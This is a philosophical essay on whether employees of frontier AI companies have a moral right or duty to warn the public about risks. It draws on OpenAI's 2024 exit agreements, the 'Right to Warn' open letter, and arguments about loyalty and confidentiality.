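# Employees' Moral Right to Warn the Public about Frontier AI Risks

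## What happened at OpenAI in 2024 and what the open letter asked for

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their employees can learn of dangers that outsiders cannot see, for instance from unpublished test results. But these employees depend on the company for their pay, and their contracts usually restrict what they may say. Whether they nonetheless have a moral right, and sometimes a duty, to warn the public is a question in the ethics of whistleblowing.

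A current or former member of an organisation blows the whistle when they disclose wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. They can go to the company's own board, a regulator or a newspaper, so a public warning, meaning a statement about risk to the press or the public, is only one kind of whistleblowing. The danger need not break any law, which matters here because lawmakers have yet to regulate many of the risks that worry people in the industry.

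The present debate began in May 2024, when journalists found that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had been making departing staff choose between keeping their shares and being free to criticise it. Less than three weeks later, in June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter from which the debate takes its name.

### The exit agreements

In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, senior researchers who led OpenAI's work on long-term safety, resigned. Leike's first public message was only "I resigned." Other former employees also said little, and people outside the company began to guess why. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a Vox article of 17 May, offered an explanation for the silence. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Anyone who signed it promised never to criticise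 the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

Vested equity means shares or profit units that an employee has already earned. Staff at technology start-ups accept a lower salary at the start in return for shares that could be worth millions if the company succeeds, according to Business Insider. The company saves cash, and because the shares vest in instalments, staff have a reason to stay. At OpenAI, equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay, according to Vox, and employees thought of the vested part much like salary already in the bank, which is why the threat was so strong. Competition for researchers has since pushed the sums higher. Quartz, citing projections that the Wall Street Journal first reported, put OpenAI's stock-based pay at $1.5 million per employee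 in 2025.

OpenAI's agreement differed from an ordinary severance deal, which an employee can turn down without losing anything they already have. Employees who refused to sign OpenAI's agreement stood to lose equity they had already earned through their work, and the company offered nothing else in return for signing. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat "egregious and unusual".

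A second Vox article, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of company documents to describe how OpenAI had pressured departing employees to sign exit agreements, as most did. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

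One person who refused to sign and hired a lawyer then received a different threat. OpenAI is a private company, so its shares do not trade on an exchange, and staff can sell only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. In new papers, the company no longer threatened to cancel his equity but said it would exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his shares but had no way to sell them.

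On 24 May, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, posted that he had signed the agreement over a year earlier only to keep his vested equity, and that he had also agreed not to disclose the agreement itself (Fortune, 2024). Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell until May 2024 whether a former employee who said nothing critical had no criticism to make or was forbidden by contract to make it.

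### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who did not sign, had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress, and he quit in April 2024. He told his team in a farewell email that he no longer trusted OpenAI to "behave responsibly" as its AI approached human abilities, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the NZ Herald.

Accounts differ on how much Daniel Kokotajlo put at stake. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth. TIME gives approximately $2 million, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives nearly $2 million. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, he said in a comment of 11 May on the web forum LessWrong that the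 equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. But Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reported that a former employee who refused to sign had lost equity worth several times their family's net worth.

The two descriptions are compatible. If the family's wealth includes the equity, and the equity was 85% of it, then the equity was worth between five and six times everything else they had. If the equity was worth $1.7 million, as Kokotajlo estimated, the family would have had about $2 million with the shares and about $300,000 without them. All of these figures are estimates because shares in a private company have no public price.

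He was prepared to give up the money. Many retellings say that he did, but that is less certain. After the Vox report, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, though Engadget noted at the time that it was unclear whether the person who had refused would get the shares back.

Kokotajlo's refusal freed him only from the non-disparagement clause. Such a clause forbids criticism, even when it is true and reveals nothing confidential. He wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak" because he remained under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. A confidentiality clause forbids disclosing specified non-public information, whether or not the disclosure is critical.

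He later told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the joint board that was supposed to review new models for major risks. He said some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this and said the tests had used no OpenAI models. Readers could not tell who was right, because the information that would settle the dispute is inside the two companies.

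### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

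On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology. He repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it. He said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

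The documents that Vox published on 22 May are hard to reconcile with this account. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated in plain language that the departing employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. The incorporation papers of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity similarly provided that a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days lost the equity. They also allowed the company to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, and gave it sole power to decide who could take part in tender offers. Altman had signed those papers on 10 April 2023. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge and did not receive a direct answer.

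Altman's signature shows that he approved the text, but he may not have read it closely, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers draft. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in a brief to a California court in April 2025 that Altman had directly lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had been in a position to hear what Altman told staff, but by the time of the brief he worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The court declined to accept the brief because its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions then at issue. The documents make Altman's account hard to believe in full, but they do not establish how much of the failure was deceit and how much was inattention.

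This probably matters less to the ethics of the case than it did to the headlines, because employees had to decide based on the papers in front of them, regardless of who at the company had read them. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, that doesn't help its case much, since most people signed and the company seldom had a reason to carry it out.

On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, it also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It promised to remove such terms from its standard exit papers. The release did not apply where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority of past employees, not all, were free of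 the clause. AIWI passes on an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, of whom five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Most people have no reason to announce their release, so little can be concluded from the low number.

OpenAI was less firm about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This forecast left OpenAI free to change the practice.

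In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that his company's standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. According to AIWI, he said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

### The open letter of 4 June

Twelve days after OpenAI's message to its former staff, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) addressed the whole industry. Seven of its thirteen signatories gave their names: Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind and was the only named signatory then employed at a frontier AI company. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Kokotajlo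 said that the current OpenAI employees did so for fear of retaliation, meaning any penalty a company imposes on employees for raising a concern.

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter without signing it as employees. Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of the neural-network methods behind current AI, and Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the signatories without charge.

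The signatories' reasoning, in brief, was that while governments do not effectively oversee these companies, insiders are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
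2. The company will provide a process through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation, and whose anonymity they can verify.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take concerns about its technology to any of those bodies or to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
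4. The company will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Hilton and colleagues put two limits on the right to warn. Their letter included a proviso on trade secrets, and they accepted that even a justified report should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They did not resolve what should happen when a detail of how a company trains its models is both a trade secret and the best evidence that a model is dangerous. The third principle would keep that detail private, while the fourth would protect an employee who publishes it as a last resort.

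The other limit the signatories accepted is that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should "initially" raise their concerns there. Until then, they may go straight to the public. How much this concedes depends on what counts as adequate, and the letter's only tests are anonymity and the list of recipients. OpenAI responded by welcoming "rigorous debate" and pointing to its existing channels, including an anonymous integrity hotline. A hotline that reports only within the company would not meet the signatories' condition, because their process must also reach regulators and an independent body.

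### What kind of right a right to warn is

The word "right" has several meanings, and people who argue about a right to warn often have different ones in mind. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld separated them in the 1910s, and three of his distinctions are useful here.

A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it. Every shopper has a liberty to take the last loaf on the shelf, but nobody has to save it for her. A claim is something another person owes her. Once she has paid for the loaf, the shop owes it to her. An immunity is protection against other people changing her rights. In many countries, workers have an immunity over the minimum wage, so a contract that sets a lower wage has no effect even if the worker signs it.

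The four principles contain all three. Permission to take concerns to the public or a regulator is a liberty, because the company would no longer treat such speech as a breach of duty. The proviso on trade secrets limits this liberty.

A liberty to speak, by itself, leaves the company free to retaliate. Kokotajlo signed nothing when he left, so he was free to criticise OpenAI, but OpenAI's documents left it free to exclude him from tender offers. The promises not to retaliate would give employees a claim against the company not to be penalised for speaking. The anonymous process would also give them a claim, but a more demanding one, because the company would have to set up and maintain the process rather than only refrain from retaliating.

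The promise not to make or enforce non-disparagement agreements is the closest the letter comes to an immunity. Hilton had a liberty to criticise OpenAI until he signed it away. If he had also had an immunity, signing would not have removed that liberty. But a company's voluntary promise cannot create a true immunity, because only a law or a court can make the clause void. A company that promises not to use such agreements still has the power to use them, and if it breaks its promise, the employee may have a justified complaint but still be bound by the contract.

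An immunity also limits the employee, because she cannot sell a promise of silence that is not binding, even if she wants to. This limit would be hard to defend if her silence affected nobody else. The case for it rests on the interests of people outside the contract who might have heard her warning.

So a "right to warn" combines a freedom to speak, a claim against retaliation and an immunity from being silenced by contract, and one can accept some of these parts without the others. Someone might hold that an employee does nothing wrong by warning the public and that the company does nothing wrong by dismissing her afterwards. Someone else might want strong protection for reports to regulators but no liberty to go to the press. The letter's demands are also separate from the moral question, since the signatories asked companies for commitments. A moral right to warn would not depend on any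 company's agreement, and a company could grant the same freedoms as a matter of policy even if employees had no such right.

A right to warn is also different from a duty to warn. Someone at liberty to speak does no wrong by speaking and, as far as that liberty goes, no wrong by keeping quiet. The letter's principles protect people who choose to speak but don't require anyone to. Kokotajlo's explanation fits this distinction. He was prepared to lose a large sum because, he wrote, he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet".

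A duty to warn is a stronger claim than a right to warn, and it needs more argument. If the duty exists, it is most plausibly pro tanto, meaning that stronger reasons can outweigh it, and what the employee stands to lose could well be such a reason. Whether Hilton did wrong by signing depends on whether he had a duty to keep himself free to warn, and on whether the threat to his equity was enough to excuse him. The duty is therefore connected to the claim against retaliation, because the better employees are protected when they speak, the less they can cite personal loss as a reason to stay silent.

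If employees have a duty to warn the people at risk, those people have a claim to the warning, and an employee who keeps quiet without sufficient reason wrongs them. The public has no ground for complaint when nobody speaks up if employees have only a liberty to warn.

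## Do employees owe their company loyalty?

An employee has a liberty to warn the public only if she has no duty to keep quiet. People who call whistleblowers traitors or snitches think she has a duty of loyalty to keep quiet.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* entry, loyalty is a disposition to stick with an association that one values for its own sake, even when this requires some sacrifice, and to protect the other party's interests or at least not endanger them. Loyalty requires more than doing one's job. A freelancer who works for whoever pays most and always delivers on time keeps her agreements without being loyal to anyone. An employee's promises and the trust that colleagues need to work together are therefore separate reasons to stay silent, and the argument from loyalty can't rely on them.

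### Why a public warning can look like betrayal

The argument starts from mutual dependence. A company can act only through its staff, who depend on it for their pay and on one another to do the work properly. Oxley and Wittkower (2011), in *Care and Loyalty in the Workplace*, think a good employee notices how much the people around her depend on her, and that her relationship with them goes beyond an exchange of favours.

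Most people also accept that belonging to a group creates obligations, even without a signed agreement. Parents owe their own children more than they owe other people's, and friends owe each other help that strangers do not. Workplaces create weaker obligations of the same kind. Someone who took a job for the salary may come to think of the company as hers, and feel proud when it does well and ashamed when it does badly. If she then publicly damages it, she harms colleagues who counted on her as one of them.

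The economist Albert Hirschman added an argument from consequences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the most credible of its type. Valuable institutions tend to decline, and if members leave at the first disappointment, nobody stays to repair them. Loyalty keeps people in place while they complain and press for change. This argument has some force at a frontier AI company, because if every cautious researcher resigned after the first bad decision, people who saw nothing wrong with it would make the next one. But the argument supports speaking up as well as staying, and it no longer applies once the institution is clearly beyond repair.

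A public warning usually hurts a company more than a resignation does. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (Bok, 1980), by the philosopher Sissela Bok, helps explain why. It identifies three elements in whistleblowing: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. The whistleblower dissents by publicly disagreeing with the people in charge or with most of her colleagues. She breaches loyalty because she opposes her own side, despite the obligations to colleagues and clients that she took on with the job. And she accuses particular people of being responsible for a danger or an abuse.

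Bok used the three elements to work out what a whistleblower has to be careful about, and did not conclude that employees should keep quiet. A whistleblower should have her facts right before she dissents in public, and she should treat the people she accuses fairly, since a charge in a newspaper can ruin a person before he has answered it. Because going public breaches loyalty, she also has a reason to try first to get the problem fixed inside the company.

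A warning about AI need not contain all three elements to the same degree. The open letter of June 2024 expressed dissent, and some managers may have considered it disloyal, but it accused no individual. Kokotajlo's account of the Bing test in India came closer to an accusation, because he described a specific release that had skipped a specific review. Bok doubted that dangers far in the future could support an accusation, because they are too remote from any one person's conduct. Many warnings about advanced AI concern such dangers. These warnings are easier to defend as dissent about the industry's direction, and the charge of betrayal is weaker when they accuse no one in particular.

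### Duska's reply

Ronald Duska, an American business ethicist, rejected the argument from loyalty altogether. In his view a whistleblower cannot be disloyal to a company, because a company is not the sort of thing to which anyone owes loyalty. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, sets out the reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Loyalty is appropriate only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward.
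2. The relationship between an employee and a company does not demand such sacrifice.
3. So a company is not a proper object of loyalty, and employees do not owe it even a pro tanto duty of loyalty.

The argument is attractive because employment differs from family life. Parents care for a sick child without expecting payment, while an employer pays for an employee's time and lets her go when it is no longer worth the money. An employee who feels bound to such an employer has mistaken a commercial relationship for a family one. OpenAI's threat to the vested equity of departing staff fits this description of an employer well.

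Corvino replied that Duska's argument fails on either of two meanings of "self-sacrifice without expectation of reward." If the phrase means something as demanding as what parents do for their children, then loyalty is not confined to relationships that demand it, because people are also loyal to football teams and old schools. If it means any effort for others that brings no extra reward, then employment does demand it, since a business could hardly function if nobody ever covered for a sick colleague or put the group's goal ahead of their own convenience.

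Oxley and Wittkower agree with Corvino that business requires some self-sacrifice, but they don't think this amounts to loyalty. Under the law of agency, an employee acts on the company's behalf and under its control, which gives her duties to promote its ends. When she works weekends or guards trade secrets, she may only be doing those duties. Oxley and Wittkower understand loyalty as an expression of care, which includes a motive as well as conduct, so a manager can require certain conduct from an employee but not loyalty. On their account, a company can deserve loyalty, for instance by looking after its staff when it has no obligation to, but employees who do their jobs and withhold loyalty don't wrong the company.

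Part of this disagreement is about what "loyalty" means. If loyalty by definition goes beyond what one owes, then nobody owes it. One can reasonably reply that a person may owe a friend a hospital visit even when he feels nothing, and that an employee may likewise owe loyal conduct. But Oxley and Wittkower do show how little this duty contains. Apart from what the employee has promised and what her role requires, it is hard to name anything definite that the company can demand as a matter of loyalty, so a duty to stay silent about a danger to outsiders would need a separate argument.

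Hajdin (2005), in *Employee Loyalty*, looked for other ways to make Duska's case. He examined four reconstructions of the argument, including Corvino's, and concluded that all four fail. The other three appeal to different features of employment, and each faces a fairly simple difficulty.

One argument against employee loyalty is that employers do not reciprocate. That may make loyalty imprudent, but loyalty does not require reciprocation, since parents can be loyal to an ungrateful teenager. Some employers also do reciprocate. A second argument is that employment is commercial, but payment does not exclude loyalty. Lawyers charge their clients, and everyone, including the clients, still expects them to be zealously loyal. A third argument is that employers and employees use each other for their own purposes. Yet people often come to value for its own sake something they took up for a purpose,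 as when two business partners become friends.

These arguments fail, but that does not show that employees owe their company loyalty. Hajdin put the burden of proof on those who claim they do. This seems right, because a loyal person favours her own side, and anyone who is worse off as a result can fairly ask for a reason.

He also argued that most employees' loyalty is bound to be weak, because publicly traded corporations can change so radically. New shareholders can bring in new managers, who can sell the part of the business that an employee cared about. She may end up loyal to a company that has little in common with the one she joined. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is publicly traded. OpenAI is not, but it has also changed a great deal. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, added a profit-making arm in 2019, and in 2025 turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a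 company whose legal purposes include a stated public good alongside profit. Someone who joined in 2016 and felt loyal to OpenAI would have had to decide at each step whether it was still the same organisation.

### Whether a warning can itself be loyal

Duska's opponents need not accept that loyalty favours silence. Corvino rejected Duska's argument but agreed that the duty of loyalty does not conflict with the duty to blow the whistle. Larmer (1992) had already argued in *Whistleblowing and employee loyalty* that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer.

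Larmer's argument, which Oxley and Wittkower discuss, is roughly that an employee who stops her employer from acting immorally is loyal to it because she serves its best interests. On this view, being loyal to someone means pursuing their best interests, which may differ from what they want, and acting immorally is never in anyone's best interests. Similarly, few people would call someone disloyal for taking an alcoholic friend to a clinic against his stated wishes.

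This argument relies on the doubtful claim that acting immorally is never in one's own interests. The philosopher Jukka Varelius examined this way of resolving the conflict and found it implausible. If a company hides a worrying test result, releases its product before its rivals and never has an accident, it may have benefited greatly from hiding the result. The company may be morally worse for it, but only some theories of well-being imply that being morally worse makes one worse off. Applying such a theory to a corporation requires a further argument, because a corporation has no character or conscience to damage in the way a person has.

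Oxley and Wittkower object on the different ground that loyal people do what they believe is good for whatever they are loyal to, and they can be wrong, especially in a workplace where everyone thinks alike. Some of the colleagues who try to silence a whistleblower are also acting out of loyalty. Oxley and Wittkower agree with Varelius that a gangster's loyalty to the mafia is coherent, even if it is repugnant, and they criticise Corvino for being inconsistent about this. Corvino accepts that a mafia underling who testifies against his boss is disloyal, but elsewhere he uses phrases such as "true devotion" and "tough love", which suggest that testifying could be loyal. It is simpler to accept that the underling was right to testify even though it was disloyal.

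For the gravest AI risks, however, we can reach Larmer's conclusion without his doubtful step. A catastrophe that killed a company's customers and staff would be bad for the company on any theory of its interests, so an employee who helps to prevent one serves the company, whether or not its managers agree. His argument is least convincing when the company would profit and strangers would bear the harm, for example if a model helped criminals defraud people who were not the company's customers. Loyalty and the public interest are most likely to conflict in such cases.

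Whether a whistleblower is loyal also depends partly on what she is trying to achieve. Oxley and Wittkower use the term "critical loyalty" for an employee who thinks a policy indefensible and stays to reform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes a loyal opposition as one that keeps within limits compatible with the good of the institution it opposes. A researcher who tells the press that a model needs another month of testing can claim to be a loyal opponent, but one who wants the government to close the company down can't, though she may still be right.

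### Appealing to the company's mission

Another way to reconcile loyalty with warning is to change what the employee is loyal to. In *Whistle Blowing and Rational Loyalty* (2004), Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers argue that employees should be loyal to their organisation's stated mission, goals, values and code of conduct, which they call "rational loyalty". On this view, an employee who exposes a breach of the code is loyal, whatever her manager thinks. In return, the organisation must institutionalise whistleblowing. The sociologist Tina Uys applied the idea to South Africa in *Rational loyalty and whistleblowing* (2008). She concluded that whistleblowing can correct wrongdoing without serious harm to both the whistleblower and the organisation only if people understand loyalty in this way.

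Some frontier AI companies look like ideal cases for rational loyalty. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, and both companies are public benefit corporations. An employee of either company who believes that its managers are endangering the public can answer a charge of disloyalty by saying that the managers abandoned the mission.

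This answer is strong when the company has made a specific commitment. Suppose it has promised that a review board will approve every new model before release, and a product team releases one without that approval. An employee who reveals this is holding the company to its own rule, and anyone with the documents can check whether the team followed it.

"Benefit humanity" is much harder to apply. A researcher may believe that the mission requires her company to delay a model, while her manager believes that delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. They disagree about what will happen, and both can sincerely claim to serve humanity. Something like this happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of undermining the mission. They also complained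 that the directors had called allowing the company to be destroyed consistent with the mission.

At most companies, the board settles such disputes. But deciding what the company will do is different from deciding what its employees may say about it. A board can be entitled to release a model over a researcher's objections without being entitled to conceal that she objected. The researcher can say that she thinks the release betrays the mission, as long as she doesn't present her reading of the mission as the company's.

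A cautious researcher who publishes confidential test results has to defend the disclosure by what it reveals and what harm it could prevent. Sincere devotion to the mission is not enough. If it were, an impatient researcher could also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because she thinks humanity suffers while the company keeps them to itself, and hardly anyone worried about AI risk would accept that.

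The right to warn also cannot come from the company's mission, because the company can rewrite it. Imagine two companies with equally dangerous models, one with a charter about humanity and one whose only stated purpose is profit. The people at risk have just as much interest in hearing about either model. Yet if the right came from the charter, staff at the profit-seeking company would not have it, and the other company could abolish it by amending the charter. The mission does weaken the company's complaint of disloyalty, since an employer that recruits people to serve humanity is badly placed to call them traitors for trying to do so.

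Even this may not satisfy a manager who feels betrayed. He is probably complaining that the employee turned on him and the team, not that she neglected the value statement. Some philosophers hold that loyalty is always to people or groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they call standing by one's principles "integrity". If they are right, rational loyalty is really integrity, and the manager's complaint still needs an answer.

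### Loyalty to colleagues

Loyalty to colleagues is easier to defend than loyalty to a company. Colleagues have feelings, can return one's care, and sometimes make sacrifices for each other that nobody will repay. They can therefore be proper objects of loyalty by Duska's test, even if the company cannot.

A public warning can hurt colleagues who had nothing to do with the danger. Outside investigators disrupt everyone's work, and the whole staff may share the disgrace. Colleagues who hold shares could also lose money if the warning frightened investors. A whistleblower ought to care about that loss, but her colleagues have no claim to a share price that depends on investors not knowing about a danger.

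Loyalty to colleagues can also be a reason to speak. Some colleagues may have raised the same concern without success, and some cannot afford to resign. Oxley and Wittkower mention loyalty to co-workers who are unable to leave as one reason an employee might stay and fight a policy. According to *Conflicting Loyalties Cognitive Abstraction Drives Whistleblowing Behavior Among Those Who Value Loyalty* (2025), potential whistleblowers may feel torn between two loyalties, one of them to a colleague whom the disclosure would harm, rather than between loyalty and fairness, as people usually describe it.

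Managers gain when employees confuse the team with the firm. "Don't let the team down" is a powerful appeal to an employee who likes her colleagues, even when three executives made the decision she objects to and most of the team never heard of it. She can ask who would suffer if she spoke out, and whether they helped create the danger. If a friend had no part in it, she might leave out his name, or tell him before he hears the news from a reporter. But she has no duty to spare him temporary awkwardness at work by leaving strangers exposed to serious harm.

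### What loyalty can still require

Loyalty allows people to favour their own side, within limits. A father may spend his savings on his own children and nothing on his neighbour's, but he may not hide from the neighbour that the playground his family's firm built is about to collapse. Similarly, an employee may give her company extra effort and the benefit of the doubt, because these are hers to give, but she has no right to sacrifice the safety of outsiders for it.

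At most, then, loyalty creates a pro tanto duty, which the risk of serious harm to the public outweighs. When the stakes are low, loyalty may still decide what an employee should do. If a company has exaggerated a chatbot's skill at writing poetry, an employee who likes her colleagues has good reason to raise the matter with them instead of the press.

Whistleblowers sometimes argue that the company had forfeited their loyalty, and sometimes that a stronger duty overrode it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions both defences. If the company has forfeited her loyalty, the employee owes it no special consideration, but if a stronger duty has only overridden that loyalty, she should still spare the company as much harm as she can. A company largely forfeits its claim to loyalty if it lies to its own safety staff or tries to keep them quiet by threatening to take away shares they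 have earned, but not if it makes an honest mistake about a hard technical question.

Where an employee still owes her company loyalty, that duty affects how she should warn the public. The Employment Law Group, a law firm, holds that an employee who discovers fraud should first use an internal channel if an effective one exists, and should cause the company no more hardship than is reasonably necessary to correct the fraud. The firm adds that an employer without a culture of compliance loses its ethical grounds for asking employees to report internally first. Applied to AI, this means that a researcher who reveals a dangerous test result should leave out an executive's embarrassing private messages if they have no bearing on the danger, but she does not have to wait for a committee that never answers.

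Former employees owe even less loyalty. Hirschman's reason for loyalty was that members should stay and repair the institution, and a former employee can no longer do that. She may still be grateful for what she learned there, but one can owe thanks without owing loyalty, as the traveller did to the Good Samaritan who rescued him. A company that wants former employees to keep quiet about danger therefore needs a different justification, such as a promise of confidentiality.

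## The case for keeping safety concerns confidential

### The promise employees make

New employees at a frontier AI company sign a confidentiality agreement before they see anything confidential. Most are well paid and could have worked elsewhere. The company lets them read its code and test results because they signed. An employee who later gives a reporter some of this material breaks her word, even if she never felt any loyalty to the company.

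The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a standard account of why promises bind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). People have good reason to want assurance about what others will do, and a promise is a way of giving it. Suppose one person intentionally leads another to expect that she will do something. She knows he wants to be sure of it, she acts in order to make him sure, and they both understand this. Under Scanlon's principle, she must then do it unless he releases her or she has a special justification for not doing it.

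A confidentiality agreement fits this description closely. The company wants to be sure that its files will stay private, the employee signs to assure it of this, and both know why she is signing. Scanlon's principle also requires her to do what she promised, so giving notice or paying compensation is not enough. A researcher who tells her manager a few days before she speaks to a newspaper still breaks her promise, and so does one who offers to return her salary.

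The public can also benefit from promises of confidentiality. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, which tests frontier models. Barnes said the exit agreement she signed with OpenAI probably affected her mainly because she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she signs, so that AI companies "can trust me with confidential information". Outside testers need access to unreleased models, and companies will show less to people who might not keep it private.

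The promise also explains why an insider needs more justification to leak information than a journalist needs to publish it. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, makes this point about Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013. The reporters who published his documents had no duty to keep them secret. Snowden had sworn to defend the Constitution, not to keep secrets, but Delmas accepts that his job may still have given him a professional duty of confidentiality.

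How much a promise binds depends partly on what was promised. Delmas takes this point from the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee and illustrates it with *The Sopranos*, a television series about the mafia. A gangster who promises his boss that he will kill a rival, or keep quiet about a murder the boss committed, has no duty to keep that promise.

Most of what an AI company's confidentiality agreement covers is innocent, such as product plans and customers' data, which makes it different from the gangster's. But an employee cannot know when she signs what else it will cover. William Saunders, who signed the open letter, observes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that companies can define confidential information as everything about them that is not public. An agreement with a definition that broad covers both the launch date of a new app and evidence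 that the app endangers its users.

Scanlon's account gives weight to what the company expects, but the company isn't entitled to have every expectation met. A landlord who makes his plumber promise not to tell the tenants about a gas leak may count on the plumber's silence, but he has no right to it. A company is in much the same position if it knows that a model already on sale helps people make a dangerous pathogen and has decided to tell nobody. But a company that finds the same fault in an unreleased model can fairly expect its staff to keep the matter private while it works on a fix.

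In the case of the model already on sale, the promise arguably creates no duty to hide the danger at all. In the case of the unreleased model, it creates a pro tanto duty, and the employee needs a reason strong enough to outweigh it, for instance that the managers have stopped the repairs and plan to release the model anyway. Even then she has broken a legitimate promise, so she owes the company an explanation. (What the promise does to outsiders who never agreed to it is a further question.)

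A defender of confidentiality can reply that the employee should not be weighing reasons. Someone who keeps her promises only when she thinks it best on balance gives others very little assurance. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a duty "exclusionary" if it requires a person to disregard some of the reasons against fulfilling it, and Delmas grants that a duty of secrecy looks exclusionary.

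Delmas's answer again draws on Brownlee, who argues that the written rules of a job are too general to fit every situation, and so sometimes conflict with the responsibilities that justify the job. Brownlee thinks the responsibilities should normally take priority. A safety researcher's job exists to keep dangerous models from reaching the public, and a rule about handling documents could one day require the researcher to let one through. Delmas admits that she summarises this argument without defending it.

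A promise can rule out some reasons for breaking it without ruling out all of them. If I promise to meet a friend at the airport, I can't stay at home because I'm tired or want to watch a film, but I can stop to help someone injured in a car crash. Likewise, a promise of confidentiality can rule out leaking to win an argument or over a modest disagreement about a release date, but still leave the employee free to act on evidence that many people may die.

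Employees may also feel more bound by confidentiality than they are. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, wrote about this in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*. He thought that people in the national security world, including the staff of corporate contractors, base much of their pride and self-respect on having been trusted with secrets, which makes promises of secrecy especially hard to break. An AI researcher may likewise dread breaking a confidentiality agreement, but her dread is poor evidence about what she ought to do.

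### Whether people would stop speaking freely at work

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, told the signatories of the open letter that they were making "a serious error", in a thread that thezvi reproduces. He accepted that whistleblowers need some protection, but thought the letter would upset a "delicate and important trust equilibrium". As he described it, staff at frontier AI companies had long been free to say in public how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and their leaders had tolerated and even supported this. In return, staff did not share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed the freedom to share it, Achiam warned, "good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings".

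His argument applies to documents as well as meetings. A leak that exposes one danger could make later ones harder to find, because employees may become less candid in what they write. An engineer who finds that a safeguard fails one time in fifty should write this down, along with her guess that the true rate is higher. If she thinks the memo may appear in a newspaper, she may leave out the guess, ask a lawyer to rewrite the memo, or mention the problem only in conversation. Her colleagues, and anyone who later investigates an accident, would then know less about the safeguard.

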